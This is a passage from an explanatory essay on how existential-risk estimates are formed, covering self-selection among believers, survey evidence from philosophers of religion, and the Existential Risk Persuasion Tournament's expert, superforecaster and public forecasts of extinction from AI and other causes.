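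Romaniega also proves a rival theorem in which ability beats diversity. It allows members to reach a deadlock, and one member of the diverse group sometimes makes an answer worse. But its assumptions favour the able group, so it can't show that specialists would forecast extinction better either. This leaves a more limited claim about accuracy, that people with different training and sources are less likely to share the same mistake, so adding them should help if they are competent enough.

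The claim about legitimacy doesn't depend on any of this. Cremer and Kemp argue that avoiding extinction is a communal project and that ordinary citizens, who would bear the risks, should have a say in which ones to take. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, an older paper on the fear that a particle collider might cause such a catastrophe, made a related complaint. The people in charge of the experiments chose which scientists to consult, and those scientists' personal standards for acceptable risk may not have been typical of the public, or even of experts in risk analysis.

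People can have the right to decide what to do about a risk without being good at estimating it. An assembly could accept the AI experts' median of 3% from the XPT and still refuse surveillance proposed as a safeguard, or accept the superforecasters' 0.38% and still demand a halt to AI development. The philosopher David Estlund draws a similar distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he grants that some citizens are more competent than others, but denies that anyone can identify them well enough to justify letting them rule the rest.

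Values can affect the estimate itself, though, when existential risk is defined broadly. One of Bostrom's definitions counts humanity's failure ever to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp point out that this would include a future in which people live sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology. Someone who would welcome that future will not want to count it as part of the risk. Estimating whether fewer than 5,000 people will be alive in 2100 requires no such judgment, which is one reason Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study extinction risk separately from the ethics of the long-term future.

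They also hope democratic control would prevent extreme measures. They think ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a spacefaring utopia. That is a reason to give citizens a veto, regardless of who estimates the probabilities.

### Who writes the briefing, and how long it lasts

Somebody has to choose what a random group reads, and any slant in the material becomes a mistake that everyone shares. The group may simply reproduce the specialists' estimates if specialists write the briefing, and may never hear about the less obvious dangers if a sceptic does. Even a fair summary of the literature would leave out objections that sceptics never bothered to publish.

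Organisers can ask both sides to write the briefing material and let each correct the other's. They can also measure how much the choice of writers affects the forecasts by recruiting several random groups and giving each a briefing by a different team. If large groups put the risk at 1% after one briefing and 6% after another, the briefings probably account for most of the difference, and recruiting more people wouldn't remove it.

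Discussion broadens what each group member knows, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it also makes their sources more alike. As a result, the members become less independent. Recording private estimates before the discussion at least preserves the opinions they formed separately.

Another objection is that a weekend doesn't replace years of study. After two days, a participant may be able to repeat an argument about AI but not tell whether its technical premises are true. She then has to trust whichever speaker seems more credible, and the group's average will partly reflect who spoke better. Someone who thinks specialists have learned things they can't easily put into a briefing has good reason to discount the result.

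Organisers could pay people to study for longer and ask for their estimates at intervals. If the estimates are still moving when the funding ends, the group hasn't finished learning. But the longer the study, the more people will leave, and those who find the danger unconvincing may leave first. In the example of the 100 people, if half of the 80 who would say 1% dropped out, the average would rise from 4.8% to 7.3%. Organisers could reduce this distortion by paying people well to stay and by counting the last estimate of everyone who leaves. After several years on a salary, though, the participants would be specialists too, with careers that depend on the subject.

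People picked at random may also be bad at judging small probabilities, however much they read. The ideal only requires choosing people without regard to their views or interest, so organisers could test a random sample on unrelated forecasting questions and keep those who score best. The group would then be more like superforecasters, but its members would not have volunteered to forecast. The test might also favour people who have learned to assume that dramatic events seldom happen, which helps on most questions but may mislead them about existential risk.

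Finally, the answer may depend on which population the random group is drawn from. Randomly chosen Americans, randomly chosen physicists and a random sample of the world's adults could all study the same material and still disagree. Similar estimates would be good evidence that the result didn't depend on who took part. If the estimates differed, organisers would have to decide whose judgment to trust, much as readers of the existing surveys do now.

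## How self-selection can produce agreement whether or not a claim is true

An organiser who pays people to study extinction can count those who drop out, but nobody counts the people who hear an argument about existential risk in ordinary life, find it unconvincing and move on. Noosphere89 quotes at length Trammell's simple model of how their departure affects opinion among those who stay. In the model, the people who know the arguments best can all end up believing a claim even if it is false.

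Suppose someone comes across an unusual claim. Trammell's examples are that Sikhism is true and that AI safety research is the best use of the world's charitable money and talent. She hears a first round of arguments. How compelling they seem to her is their true strength plus a random error that averages zero, so some people overrate them and others underrate them. If they seem compelling enough, she explains her remaining objections and hears a second round in reply. Otherwise she leaves. She makes the same choice after every round, so only people who found the earlier arguments compelling hear the later ones.

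In symbols, she stays if

*s* + *e* ≥ *t*,

where *s* is the argument's true strength, *e* is her error and *t* is how compelling it must seem to hold her interest. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, an argument whose strength is 0.25 above the threshold keeps about 60% of its hearers. One that is 0.84 above it keeps about 80%.

### Ten thousand hearers

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people hear the first of five arguments for a claim. Each argument persuades 80% of the people who hear it if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. Anyone who finds an argument unpersuasive leaves immediately.

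| People remaining | Claim false (60% per step) | Claim true (80% per step) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| After argument 1 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| After argument 2 | 3,600 | 6,400 |
| After argument 3 | 2,160 | 5,120 |
| After argument 4 | 1,296 | 4,096 |
| After argument 5 | 778 | 3,277 |

Everyone who finishes believes the claim in both columns, so a visitor who polls the finishers will find 100% agreement whether the claim is true or false. That agreement is no evidence either way. The number of finishers doesn't help unless the visitor also knows how many people started. A field of 3,277 believers could remain from 10,000 people who heard a true claim, or from about 42,000 who heard a false one.

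The share of hearers who finish is evidence about whether the claim is true. A hearer picked at random from the original 10,000 has a 32.8% chance of ending up persuaded if the claim is true and a 7.8% chance if it is false. Her being persuaded is therefore about 4.2 times as likely if the claim is true, while her not being persuaded is about 1.4 times as likely if it is false.

Most hearers end up unpersuaded in both columns, so anyone who informs a random group to settle the question cannot simply go by the majority. If three out of ten random hearers were persuaded, a majority would have rejected the claim, yet the result would favour its truth by about 8 to 1. To interpret such a result, an organiser needs to know how many people a true claim of that kind would normally persuade, and nobody knows this for claims about extinction.

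Even very poor arguments persuade some people. If each of the five arguments were half a standard deviation too weak to deserve further attention, it would still persuade about 31% of its hearers by luck. About 28 of the 10,000 hearers would accept all five. In an audience of a million, about 2,800 would, enough to staff several research institutes.

The example assumes that a person who overrates one argument is no more likely to overrate the next, but some people are easier to persuade than others. If a tenth of the hearers would accept any argument, and the first argument still persuaded 60% of the whole audience for a false claim and 80% for a true one, 1,476 people would end up persuaded of the false claim and 3,562 of the true one. The fact that a random hearer was persuaded would then favour the claim being true by only 2.4 to 1.

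Real people also don't hear arguments in sequence. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the post, suggested that people engage with all the arguments at different rates and get fed up with the subject as a whole. Steiner didn't think this made much difference, and it shouldn't, as long as the people who leave are the ones who found the arguments unconvincing.

### Why each sceptic seems to be wrong

Trammell thinks the effect is more disturbing when the case for a claim is a long chain of individually plausible steps. In the example of the false claim, the 9,222 people who end up unpersuaded have different reasons. Of these, 4,000 reject the first step, 2,400 the second, 1,440 the third, 864 the fourth and 518 the fifth. Whichever step a sceptic rejects, 60% of the people who considered it accepted it. The 778 believers accepted every step, so they all think her objection fails.

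A believer can therefore debate one sceptic after another and each time find that nearly everyone familiar with the reply thinks it is good. He would find this whether or not the claim was true. He learns from winning the debates that each step is more popular than the objection to it, but more than nine in ten of the people who heard the argument have still rejected at least one step.

The same arithmetic applies to one person's beliefs. Someone who is 80% confident of the first of five steps, and 80% confident of each later step if the ones before it hold, should be only 33% confident of all five. If they consider objections one at a time and treat each as answered once they find it unlikely, they may never notice how much total doubt remains.

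### Which arguments get written

So far everyone has had the same five arguments to consider. But somebody has to develop an argument before anyone can hear it, and some kinds of argument attract more paid work than others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for warning that AI could kill everyone, pays people to communicate its research. Sceptics have complained that no equivalent institute paid anyone to explain why MIRI was wrong.

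One-sided searching can mislead readers even if every published argument is honest. Suppose a team investigates ten possible arguments for a claim and publishes those that survive scrutiny. Each has a 60% chance of surviving if the claim is true and a 40% chance if it is false, independently of the others. The team publishes four. A reader who knows only about those four might multiply the odds by 1.5 for each and conclude that they favour the claim by about 5 to 1. If he also knew about the six that failed, he would conclude that the evidence was 2.25 to 1 against the claim.

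A member of MIRI's staff replied that the organisation's history doesn't fit the complaint. MIRI was founded to create advanced AI as fast as possible. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky came to fear the technology a few years later, after re-examining his assumption that it would turn out well. The investor Peter Thiel, MIRI's first big donor, had liked its optimism and stopped supporting it when he decided it had become too gloomy. So money doesn't seem to explain why MIRI changed its mind. But this is evidence about the founders, not about people who joined later knowing what MIRI believed. And a group that reached its view honestly can still spend years afterwards looking mainly for arguments that support it.

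He also pointed out that if a danger were real, we would expect people to write a lot about it. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats the volume of MIRI's output as a sign of bias, but how much to trust the output still depends on how hard anyone looked for counterarguments.

He also replied that the strongest incentives push the opposite way. Machine learning is a much larger field than AI safety, and its members have financial and social reasons to say that their work isn't dangerous. However, he thought that wanting to seem respectable also led many of them to avoid the subject altogether. If so, the people best able to write the sceptical case had a reason not to, which partly supports the complaint.

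On his account, the respectable opinion has also changed. Around 2010, effective altruists had reason to play down the idea that AI might kill everyone, because it sounded cranky. By 2023, their leaders and biggest funders were worried, and the comfortable position was a medium-sized probability, high enough to take AI seriously but lower than MIRI's. That sort of pressure would bring people's stated estimates closer together even if they privately disagreed, raising some and lowering others.

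### Early claims that drive critics away

A group's worst arguments can protect its better ones from criticism. Noosphere89 quotes a writer called 1a3orn, who compares this to scam emails that promise a fortune in return for an advance fee. The story is so implausible that sensible people delete it immediately, so the swindlers don't waste time on anyone who would have caught on later. Similarly, a movement with an off-putting early claim may face few objections to its later claims, because the people who would have objected have already left. An abrasive leader can have the same effect, since fewer people will read him and his followers may take the silence as a sign that nobody can refute him.

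1a3orn thinks that belief systems of this kind would tend to survive because they meet less opposition, regardless of what their members intended.

If the first argument for the false claim persuaded 10% of its hearers instead of 60%, the number who accept it but reject a later argument would fall from 5,222 to 870. If one in 200 of these people wrote a rebuttal, the later arguments would receive about four rebuttals instead of 26.

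But the number of believers also falls, from 778 to 130, so there are as many informed critics per believer as before. An off-putting claim makes a field more one-sided only if it repels careful people more than credulous ones. That is plausible when the claim rests on a bad argument, but less obvious when it merely sounds strange, because people can be put off by strangeness without being good judges of evidence.

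### The case of philosophy of religion

Surveys of philosophers show that a self-selected group of specialists can hold very different views from the wider profession. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that 18.9% of respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards theism, and 66.9% towards atheism. Among specialists in philosophy of religion, 69.5% favoured theism, according to *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?*, an essay that disputes what the atheist majority proves. Excluding these specialists, who made up 141 of the 1,785 respondents, would lower the proportion of theists to about 15%.

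Either believers are more likely to enter philosophy of religion, or studying its arguments makes people believe. To investigate this, De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked philosophers of religion how they came to the subject and whether their beliefs had changed. She recruited them through a mailing list and philosophy blogs, and 139 gave complete or nearly complete answers. Of these, 43.9% named their religious upbringing, identity or experience as a reason for specialising. A third cited philosophical interest, and a fifth cited their education, such as an inspiring teacher. Only 7.2% said they wanted to spread or defend their views.

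Most of the theists seem to have believed before they specialised. Only 11 of the 85 said they had once been atheists or agnostics. Of the 33 atheists and agnostics, 12 had once been religious believers. If all 23 returned to their earlier positions, there would be 86 believers instead of 85. Changes of mind therefore explain none of the field's theist majority, at least among those still in the field to answer.

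The same figures are a poor basis for judging the arguments, because they can support either side. De Cruz emphasises that people who ended up as atheists or agnostics were more likely to have switched than those who ended up as theists, which seems to favour the case against God. But when people are grouped by where they started, about a third of the non-believers became theists (11 of 32), while only 14% of the believers became non-believers (12 of 86).

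Trammell's model is a reason to be cautious about both readings. A non-believer who thought the arguments for God were feeble had little reason to make a career of studying them, so the survey would tend to miss him. It would also miss a believer who lost her faith and moved to another subject. Without knowing how many people of each kind the survey missed, nobody can tell which arguments were more persuasive.

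Prior belief may also affect how people judge the arguments they do hear. De Cruz cites studies in which theist philosophers of religion rated arguments for God more highly, and atheists rated arguments against God more highly. Trammell's model produces agreement without this bias, since the errors in it average zero. If people who already believe a claim also tend to overrate the arguments for it, more of them will stay to the end.

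De Cruz nevertheless thinks self-selection alone is not a compelling reason for philosophers to give up their views. She uses the philosopher Katia Vavova's principle that people should revise a belief if learning what influenced it gives them good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A Christian who discovers that he took up the subject because of his upbringing has no such reason, unless Christians are worse at philosophy. But De Cruz warns him not to infer from his like-minded colleagues that philosophers in general agree with him.

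Her conclusion is about what specialists should believe after studying the arguments. Outsiders who defer to specialists because so many of them agree are in a worse position, since self-selection can account for that agreement.

De Cruz is more troubled by the views that philosophers of religion never consider. Most of them come from a Christian or post-Christian background, so they have mainly compared Christianity, generic theism and scientific naturalism, and have largely ignored other views, such as Jain or Mormon ones. Specialists can't be confident that they have found the best view if accidents of recruitment kept them from considering most of the alternatives. Similarly, members of a small field that studies human extinction might examine the dangers that first attracted them in great detail and overlook others.

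The atheist majority among other philosophers isn't a neutral standard either. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* argues that undergraduates often find philosophy hostile to religion, so religious students are less likely to continue. The secular philosophers who remain then design the courses that the next students take. The essay doesn't measure this effect, but it identifies a difficulty with using the rest of a profession to correct its specialists, because the other members also chose to be there.

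Bourget and Chalmers invited philosophers to take a survey, and 23% completed it. They tried to correct for selection by using rough data on specialism and gender to adjust for differences between respondents and non-respondents. This changed few results by more than three percentage points. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, such as how much people enjoy being asked for their opinions.

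The survey's design made it possible to measure one effect of enthusiasm. Everyone had to answer 50 questions, some of them assigned at random, and could volunteer to answer up to 50 more. Across all answers, 43.3% would choose to be immortal and 39.9% would not. Among people who got the question as part of their compulsory 50, only 36.7% would choose it and 44.1% would not. Including answers from people who volunteered for the question was enough to reverse which answer was more common.

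### When the model does not apply

Selection distorts a poll less when people study a subject for reasons unrelated to their views on it. If all 10,000 hearers had to stay to the end for their jobs, a poll of the informed would find that 33% accepted a true claim but only 8% a false one. In a real field, if people who entered by accident are about as worried as colleagues who joined out of concern, selection at the point of entry probably isn't raising the average level of worry by much.

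Some people also stay even though they are unconvinced. The speaker in the talk *Will AI end everything?* recalls visiting California in 2008 and meeting Anna Salamon, who explained the case for working on AI risk. The speaker wasn't persuaded but promised to think about it, and was still thinking years later. In Trammell's model, this person would have left after the first conversation.

Not many sceptics need to stay in a field to make its opinion informative again. If half of those who reject each argument stay, perhaps because someone pays them to, 3,277 people will be left at the end for the false claim, and 24% of them will have accepted all five arguments. For the true claim, 5,905 will be left, and 55% will have accepted all five. Learning that a random member of the field believes the claim would then favour its truth by about 2.3 to 1. That is weaker evidence than the 4.2 to 1 from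 a random hearer, but much better than nothing. A funder could therefore make its own field more credible at low cost by paying sceptics to stay.

Agreement would also be stronger evidence if people judged arguments accurately. If their errors were a quarter as large as before, the five poor arguments that left 28 believers out of 10,000 would almost certainly leave none. The existence of a sizeable field would then show that its arguments were fairly good. This is one way selection can track good reasons, as defenders of the specialists say it does. Accurate judgment is harder to rely on for existential risk, where people get little feedback.

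The hardest exception is that very few people may be able to judge the arguments. Noosphere89 points out that in some fields a handful of exceptional people account for much of the progress. If existential risk is like that, a small group with an extreme opinion might be right while everyone else fails to follow the reasoning. To outsiders, that group would look just like one that was wrong and agreed only because of self-selection.

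The opinions of random hearers would then be little help. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 can reliably tell whether the claim is true, and each argument persuades 60% of the others whether or not the claim is true. About 870 people will end up persuaded if the claim is true and 770 if it is false, so learning that a random hearer was persuaded raises the odds that the claim is true by a factor of only 1.13. The opinions of the 100 would show whether the claim is true, but an organiser would have to identify them by some test other than whether they believe it.

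How much this matters depends on the subject. Noosphere89 quotes a passage saying that ability matters most in pure mathematics and theoretical physics, where the best people can see things earlier and with less evidence. The passage suggests that machine learning depends less on ability, because experiments and engineering have contributed so much. Estimating extinction risk also requires judgments about governments, companies and wars, and nobody has shown that only a few exceptional people can make those judgments.

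## The tournament that asked experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions

Trammell's model implies that people who stay with a subject will take its dangers more seriously than most people would after hearing the same arguments. Testing this requires asking different groups the same questions, which nobody had done systematically for extinction before 2022. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when he and Tetlock planned the XPT, many people were relying on the personal estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Other published figures were hard to compare because "AI risk" could mean anything from people finding AI annoying to the end of humanity. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions so that all participants would be forecasting the same events.

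### How the tournament worked

The XPT had 169 participants, but the organisers' own summaries differ on how many were experts. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's figures are correct, since the full tournament report lists 80 experts, with 32 on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear war, 9 on climate change and 15 on long-run risks in general. The experts' medians for pandemics and nuclear war therefore come from about a dozen people each.

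Everyone answered the questions about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI spending. Participants first forecast alone. In the second stage, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, so an AI researcher might work with a climate scientist. The organisers then merged expert teams with superforecaster teams. In the last stage, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, which produced more than five million words. Clancy reports that they typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and considers the results the best forecasts anyone could feasibly have obtained, though not necessarily correct ones.

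The organisers set aside money to reward accuracy on questions that would resolve by 2024 and 2030. Participants also voted on which teammates had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. When the first batch of questions resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups had scored almost identically.

Neither payment encourages accuracy about 2100, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-run risks. Participants gave their own estimates unpaid and earned money for closely predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Most of the published medians are based on the unpaid estimates.

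Karger cited an experiment in support of paying people to predict other people's answers. He and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them short-run questions. One group got no reward for accuracy, one earned money for being close to the truth, and one earned money for being close to a set of superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid group. But Karger pointed out that someone paid to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a difficult subject might do best to answer 50%. Superforecasters' answers were a good target because superforecasters are known to be accurate on short-run questions, but nobody knows how good a target their answers are on extinction.

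In the XPT, the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. That may be a sign that the lower estimates are better, but it could also be because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. If people assume that others roughly agree with them, someone who puts extinction from AI at 20% will miss both groups' medians by a wide margin, while someone at 1% will come close. This can't be the whole explanation, because the fifth of superforecasters who predicted others best had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI, well below the medians they were trying to predict.

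### The medians for 2100

The table shows the final median forecasts for events by 2100. Most come from the Institute's announcement and Karger's interview, and the pathogen figures come from Clancy. For AI, nuclear war and pathogens, the experts are specialists in that risk.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2% | 6 |
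| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from natural causes other than disease | 0.004% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 8.14% | 3.62% | 2.2 |

The gap between the groups depends on whether one measures it in percentage points or as a ratio. On extinction from nuclear war, the experts' figure is only half a percentage point higher than the superforecasters', but it is seven times as large. Karger advises choosing the measure that suits the decision. Someone multiplying a probability by the cost of a disaster should look at the ratio, because an estimate eight times as high justifies eight times the spending. Someone trying to keep a risk below a fixed ceiling, such as 5%, needs the absolute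 level.

Most of the eightfold gap between experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of extinction from AI seems to come from disagreement about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, and little of it from disagreement about whether such a catastrophe would end in extinction. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast suggests that experts give an AI catastrophe about a 25% chance of ending in extinction, and superforecasters about 19%. These figures are rough, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of individual forecasters' ratios.

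The experts and superforecasters also disagree little about how capable AI will become. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. Their median dates for AI having written three *New York Times* bestsellers were 2038 and 2050. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Astral Codex Ten quotes a later survey in which superforecasters assumed that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. Their median probability of extinction from AI rose only from 0.38% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure without that assumption.

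Karger's summary of the written arguments supports the same conclusion. The less worried participants expected progress to slow somewhat, but they were also more confident that people would learn to align AI systems with human values, and that regulation or collective restraint would keep dangerous systems out of use. AI researchers have no obvious advantage in judging whether governments and companies will show that restraint or regulate effectively.

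Both groups expected engineered pathogens to become more dangerous relative to natural ones. The superforecasters thought a natural pathogen was twice as likely as an engineered one to kill 1% of humanity by 2030 (0.5% against 0.25%). For 2100, they thought an engineered pathogen was slightly more likely to do so.

The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, engineered pathogens (0.01%) and natural causes add up to less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. Each forecaster may still have been consistent, because the median of a total can differ from the total of the medians. Medians also hide extreme answers. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 5 of 157 forecasters put the probability of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and 10 of 161 did so for extinction from nuclear war. Raising those zeros to one in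 a million would not change the medians.

One reader of the announcement noticed how narrow the margins of error are. For extinction from any cause, the upper bound of the superforecasters' 95% confidence interval is only twice the lower bound. That interval estimates how much the median would vary if the organisers sampled other similar people. It doesn't measure how far such people's forecasts might be from the truth.

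### What the agreement on natural causes rules out

Before the tournament, Karger thought the experts might be more worried about everything, perhaps because they were worse at handling small probabilities. Their forecast for natural dangers such as asteroids and solar flares counts against that. Experts and superforecasters both put this risk at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, so the experts evidently don't inflate every risk and can give a very low probability when they have a reason to.

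They could still be biased about AI. A nervous person and a calm one can look up the same record of asteroid impacts and give the same answer, but temperament can affect an estimate more when there is no such record.

Natural pandemics are an intermediate case. Astral Codex Ten estimates from history alone that there is about a 20% chance of one killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Forecasters must also judge how much modern medicine has lowered that risk. The experts estimated about 8% and the superforecasters about 4%, a twofold difference despite centuries of data. For extinction from AI, which has no past cases, the difference is eightfold.

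The gap seems to grow as the historical record becomes less useful. Self-selection bias among the experts would produce this pattern, but so would greater knowledge, because specialist knowledge matters most when outsiders can't rely on a historical rate. The agreement on natural causes therefore rules out the crudest explanation of the gap, but both of the main explanations remain possible.

### How little the forecasts moved

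AI experts' median forecast of the chance of extinction from AI fell from 6% at the start of the tournament to 3% at the end, while superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times.

Both groups lowered their forecasts, so the superforecasters ended slightly further from where the experts had started. If the experts had known alarming facts that the superforecasters didn't, months of discussion should have raised the superforecasters' forecasts. Either the experts had few such facts, or they failed to convey them, or the superforecasters heard them and weren't swayed. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views.

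Even the fall in the experts' median may not be due to persuasion. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the fall is statistically significant by the usual test, but only if the forecasts are independent, and teammates had been reading each other's arguments. He also suggested that news of growing attention to AI safety might have reassured some experts during those months.

Dropouts complicate the comparison further. According to a comment on the announcement, 51% of the experts left before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Departures can change a median even if no one changes their mind. Suppose nine experts put a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 15% and 20%. The median is 6%, but it falls to 3% if the four most worried experts leave.

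That example assumes that the final median leaves out people who quit. Grilo's data include 163 forecasts of extinction from AI, but only about 110 people can have stayed to the end, so the dataset must include some forecasts from people who left. If the published medians include those forecasts too, they would instead understate how far a full group would have moved, because those people's answers stopped changing when they left. Karger thinks that the people who left wouldn't have changed their minds much anyway, and that the final medians are close to what a full group would have given.

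The format probably didn't help. Participants argued in writing on an online platform, mostly with people they knew only by username. In a comment on the announcement, one participant wrote that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Karger, who read the exchanges as an administrator, thought some were excellent but compared others to ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure.

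Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, also thought that 59 questions spread the discussion too thinly. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he says many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. After McCluskey pointed to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that person began to think the problem might be solvable, but probably had other doubts that the two never discussed.

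More time and news don't seem to have closed the gap either. The Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most kept their forecasts. In a later project, worried and sceptical forecasters debated only AI and ended almost as far apart as they began.

### People who worried about one risk worried about others

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris two possible explanations. The risks may be connected. If advanced AI makes it easier to build biological weapons, for instance, anyone who expects rapid AI progress should raise their estimates of several risks. Or people may have a general view of how fragile the world is and apply it to every danger. He doesn't think researchers can use the tournament to distinguish between these explanations.

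The second explanation would weaken the case for deferring to specialists. Suppose an AI expert's technical knowledge supports an estimate of 1%, but she triples it because she has a gloomy view of human institutions. Her 3% then partly reflects a judgment that has little to do with AI. If she also triples her estimates for nuclear war and pandemics for the same reason, a reader might mistake the three high estimates for independent warnings.

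### Who took part

The organisers contacted groups that work on existential risk, university departments and research labs. They also advertised on blogs, on Twitter and through their professional contacts. About 500 people applied, and analysts picked the experts by reviewing applicants' publications and work histories. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, meaning that the organisers took suitable volunteers instead of drawing at random from a defined population. He said that the experts were perhaps younger than people would expect, and that AI had the most experts because it had the most questions. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a fraction of the participants. The organisers say the experts included well-published AI researchers from leading labs.

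About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is unusually common in that movement, so the experts' median forecast of AI risk was probably higher than a broader sample of AI specialists would have given. But the experts didn't simply repeat the movement's best-known estimates. Ord put existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1% over a century, while the XPT's nuclear experts put the risk of extinction alone at 0.55% over a shorter period.

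The experts' median may also have been higher because only people willing to spend months on the project took part. One reader of the announcement suggested that joining a forecasting tournament is normal for a superforecaster but unusual for a busy academic, so the academics who joined might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI will kill everyone. The high dropout rate among experts is consistent with this, since many may have had second thoughts, but they may also have left because they had less free time. The reader proposed testing participants' personalities and recruiting university staff who work on unrelated subjects as a comparison group.

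Karger suspects that the most alarmed experts were too busy to take part, which would have lowered the median. He isn't very worried about this, because the XPT's experts gave similar answers to those in earlier studies. But those studies also relied on experts who had chosen their subject and agreed to take part. If the same people tend to be missing from every study, the results will be similar but all wrong in the same direction.

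The three superforecasters who turned Karger down because they doubted the risks would have lowered their group's median if they had joined, but probably not by much. The median of 89 forecasts is the 45th from the bottom. Adding three zeros would move it to midway between the 43rd and 44th original forecasts. The effect would be larger if many others had the same doubts and never replied. If 30 more superforecasters had joined and answered zero, the median would have been the 30th original forecast.

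If the way superforecasters were recruited raised their median, a more complete sample would be even further from the experts. Ties to effective altruism and openness to strange ideas push the experts' median up, while the absence of worried experts who were too busy to take part pushes it down. The presence of effective altruists is documented, but nobody has counted the missing experts, so the experts' median is more likely to be too high than too low as a summary of what specialists in general believe.

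### What the public said

The Institute also used Prolific, a paid-survey website, to survey 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. Their median forecast was 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger at first wondered what the tournament had added if random people on the internet would give much the same answers.

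The researchers then asked the same people again in a different format. Respondents first saw ten events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), an American dying from lightning (about 1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (about 1 in 10 million). They then filled in the missing number in "1 in X" for each risk. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before. The median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower than before.

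A follow-up survey casts doubt on whether the low figures show what people really believe once they understand the scale. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples, several respondents chose the lowest one that remained. They seem to have meant that extinction was less likely than anything else on the page, and the probability they gave depended on which examples were listed.

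The low figures are also hard to reconcile with other evidence. The public's estimate of 1 in 15 million covers extinction from any cause, including natural causes. Experts and superforecasters both put the risk from natural causes alone at about 1 in 25,000, which is 600 times higher. The public's figure can be right only if both groups' estimates were far too high for the danger on which they had the best data.

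The 1 in 15 million estimate doesn't fit the public's other answers either. Williams reports that the median respondent expected humanity to die out in the year 2500, compared with 6261 for the experts and 15,000 for the superforecasters. If the yearly risk stays constant, a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 gives humanity an even chance of lasting about another 1,000 years, while a 1 in 15 million chance gives it an even chance of lasting about another 800 million years.

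That doesn't show the 5% is right, because the respondents may not have thought hard about the year 2500 either. They also expected only 9 billion more people to be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, that many people will be born in about 70 years, four centuries before the date they gave for extinction. One reader guessed that the respondents had imagined a disaster or two and picked a year.

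The ratio between the public's answers changed less from one survey to the next than the answers themselves did. The median estimate for extinction from AI was two-fifths of the median for extinction from any cause in the first survey and half of it in the second. Two pairs of medians are weak evidence, but they suggest that such a survey can measure roughly what share of the risk people attribute to AI, even though it can't measure how large they think the risk is.

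The experiment added examples and switched from percentages to odds at the same time, so it can't show which change mattered more. People mostly see percentages used for reasonably likely events, such as rain or an election result, and odds of one in a million used for lotteries. Readers of the announcement proposed separating the two effects by giving one group the same rare events as percentages and another group the "1 in X" format with only common events, such as a die landing on five.

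An example can also raise an estimate. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed below one in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true answer of about 1 in 50,000. Karger and his colleagues have begun testing different ways of asking for estimates, using questions like this one whose answers they can check.

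### Would the experts' numbers survive the same test?

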